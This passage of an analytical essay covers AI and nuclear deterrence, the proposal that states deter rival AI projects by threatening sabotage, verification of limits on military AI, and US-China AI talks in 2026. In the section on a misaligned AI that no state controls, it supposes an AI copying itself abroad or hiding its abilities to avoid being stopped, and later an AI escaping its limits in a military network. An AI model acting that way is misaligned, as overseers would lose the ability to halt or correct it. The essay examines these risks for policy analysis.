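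If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, expanding a force from 40 launchers to 80 would reduce the chance of losing all of them from 67 to 45 per cent. That would mean a race to build new forces, and hiding launchers and using decoys might be cheaper. Horowitz points out that an attacker would have to expect the defender to actively hide its launchers in a crisis, and that many other things could go wrong in a strike on dozens of moving targets.

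On submarines, he cites Task Force Ocean, an American naval research effort to gather ocean data and train software to track submarines better than people do. He doubts that such software will make submarines easy to find, even British and Chinese ones, which have to pass through known narrow waters. But he accepts that the risk would grow if AI, batteries and other technologies improved faster than most experts assume.

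Uncrewed vehicles could also help the defender. A country with few nuclear weapons might keep nuclear-armed uncrewed submarines at sea for months, because they would be harder to destroy there than in port. This might strengthen its ability to retaliate after a first strike, but only by giving software more control over nuclear weapons, with nobody on board to correct a mistake.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

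A state that fears its rival's AI might try to stop the rival from building it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state could degrade a rival's training run with a covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres.

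*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state's project to build superintelligence gives rivals reason to act whether it succeeds or fails. A state that succeeded might gain a "strategic monopoly" by finding every submarine and mobile launcher, or by building missile defences that no retaliation could penetrate. A state that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone. The argument also requires that rivals can detect such a project in time and damage it without unacceptable consequences for themselves, and that the state behind it would rather stop than have it sabotaged. The paper considers sabotage relatively easy and holds that the leading AI powers already deter each other in this way.

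A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is in one respect more credible than a threat of nuclear retaliation. Sabotage, if done in time, prevents the outcome the state fears, while a president whose country has already suffered a nuclear attack may gain nothing by firing back. The threat also works partly by denial, since the builder expects to lose what it has spent without getting the AI.

Detection matters because the builder may start a project in the hope of keeping it secret. Suppose a project costs 20 and has a 50 per cent chance of producing an advantage worth 100, so that it is worth 30 on average after costs. If rivals have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the project and a 90 per cent chance of stopping it once detected, its chance of success falls to 14 per cent. The project is then worth 14 − 20 = −6, and the builder does not start. If the chance of detection is only 50 per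 cent, the project is still worth 7.5.

Large data centres are hard to hide, but outside observers cannot easily tell what runs in them. Suppose 5 in 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and intelligence services flag 80 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the others. They would flag 4 real bids and 9.5 ordinary projects, so about 70 per cent of the sabotage would hit states that had done nothing unusual. A state that expects sabotage whether or not it bids for dominance has less reason to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making data centres more transparent, which would help reduce both missed bids and false alarms if the builder cooperated.

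Thresholds are harder to define than in nuclear deterrence, where an explosion is unmistakable. AI systems improve through a series of new models, and no single model has to mark the start of a bid for dominance. A builder could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. If rivals set a low threshold to prevent this, they would threaten much of the AI industry. Hendrycks and colleagues include defining thresholds among the "wicked" problems, which have no clear technical solution.

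The risk of escalation could make the threat of sabotage less credible. Suppose the saboteur would lose 100 if the project gave its rival dominance, and the chance of that is 50 per cent. Sabotage that works 90 per cent of the time reduces the saboteur's expected loss by 45. If sabotage has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war in which the saboteur would lose 300, the expected loss from war is 30 and it goes ahead. If the chance of war is 20 per cent, the expected loss is 60 and it does not. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce this danger by communicating the steps of escalation clearly and placing data centres away from cities. But armed forces that plan with commercial language models may depend on the same data centres, and could interpret an attack on those centres as the start of a wider war.

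**A misaligned AI that no state controls** is the most serious difficulty. The threat of sabotage can deter a government only if that government can stop its own project. If the AI has already copied itself to computers abroad, its government may be unable to stop it even if it wants to, and bombing the original data centre may achieve little. An AI that wanted to keep running and expected sabotage would have a reason to copy itself early or hide its abilities. Covert sabotage that corrupted the training data might even cause the misalignment.

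Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over AI a thousand times smarter than people, VOA reports. The threat of sabotage could still make a builder more careful before it lost control of its system, since rivals would have reason to sabotage a project that looked unsafe. Once control was lost, rival states would need to cooperate to contain the system, as participants in RAND's Los Angeles exercise wanted to do.

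Past sabotage has caused delays more clearly than it has deterred anyone. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed an estimated 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran continued its nuclear programme. A delay could matter more in AI if it allowed time for safety work or an agreement. The proposal is most plausible for a few enormous, visible projects run by governments that can halt them, and much less plausible for a system already spread across many countries.

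### Limits that a rival might be able to check

The need to check compliance with a limit on delegation depends on *c*, the loss a state would suffer from its own AI. If *c* is above 1, good testing gives the state enough reason for restraint, even if it doesn't trust its rival. If *c* is lower, each state wants to delegate even when the other does not, so any agreement has to leave a state that cheats worse off.

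The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, is most useful where *c* is high. States that endorse it agree that they should test military AI throughout its life, train the people who use it, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to Horowitz, but it is not legally binding and has no inspectors. Neither China nor Russia had joined by the end of 2024. Other states can see who has endorsed it and read what they publish, but cannot check whether an air force tested its targeting software properly. A state that follows the Declaration may still find faults in its own systems, which could persuade it to hold back whatever its rivals do.

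Horowitz also proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The 1972 agreement set rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other, and the two navies met regularly to discuss violations. The new agreement would create a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning, and could build on existing talks between the United States and China on maritime incidents.

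Rules of this kind could cover how close an uncrewed boat may come to a crewed ship, or what signal it must give before it turns. Both navies could use their own radar and cameras to check compliance, without seeing each other's code. Three hundred encounters without a violation would suggest a violation rate below 1 per cent. The rival would have more reason to believe this figure than one from the other side's simulations, because it would have seen each encounter. The record would be weak evidence of how the boat would behave in a crisis or after a software update, and it would not show whether a person or a machine had chosen the boat's course.

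Inspectors of AI systems can count chips, measure a data centre's electricity use, and confirm that a locked switch separates a warning computer from a launch circuit. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chip inventories and firmware that reports a chip's location, mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. These methods could reveal how much computing power a state has and where it is, but not how much authority a commander has given a model, since the commander could change that setting after the inspectors left. The New START treaty allowed American and Russian inspectors to make up to 18 visits a year to count weapons, and adding a missile to a silo takes longer than changing a setting.

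Slow detection makes an agreement much harder to sustain. Suppose two states meet in a long series of crises with the payoffs of the original game. If one cheats, it gets 4 in each crisis until the other finds out, and then both delegate and get 2. If the other state detects the cheating after one crisis, keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when the chance that each crisis will be followed by another is at least 50 per cent. If detection takes five crises, that chance has to be at least 87 per cent. A physical switch that takes weeks to remove is therefore better than a software limit that a state can drop overnight, even if both impose the same restraint.

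Inspecting capabilities could also have the effect Armstrong and colleagues warn about, by showing two states that they are nearly level. An agreement could reduce this risk by letting inspectors examine safeguards without measuring the models' performance.

### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The United States and China held their first round of formal talks on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which don't mention weapons and closely match, except that one refers to "super intelligence" and the other to AI.

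The talks have produced little in public since then. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been technical discussions but "we don't have anything to announce", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. A week later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

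The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go beyond the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains it. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries should keep AI under human control but did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech-language report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

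The two governments would have to decide which actions count as major and how much a person must do. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither has explained how it would monitor compliance. A commander who approved a whole campaign and one who approved each strike could both claim to have kept a human involved. Each side can currently verify only what the other says in public, and their public accounts differ on this point.

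The incident channel is easier to test. Either side could send a trial message every day and measure how long the other takes to answer, but this would not show whether the other would report a real incident. Suppose that reporting an incident does a government 5 units of harm by revealing a weakness, and that a rival who discovered the incident itself would mistake it for an attack and do 30 units of damage. The government should report the incident only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above one in six. It would probably report a drone that had crossed the border. It might not report an AI that had escaped its limits inside a closed military network, although the rival would also want to know about that.

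Who runs the channel will matter too. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who both handle economic policy, led the September talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Economic officials can exchange methods for testing commercial models, but they cannot order a drone squadron to stop firing. The report also says the two governments had confirmed another round for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade framework. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
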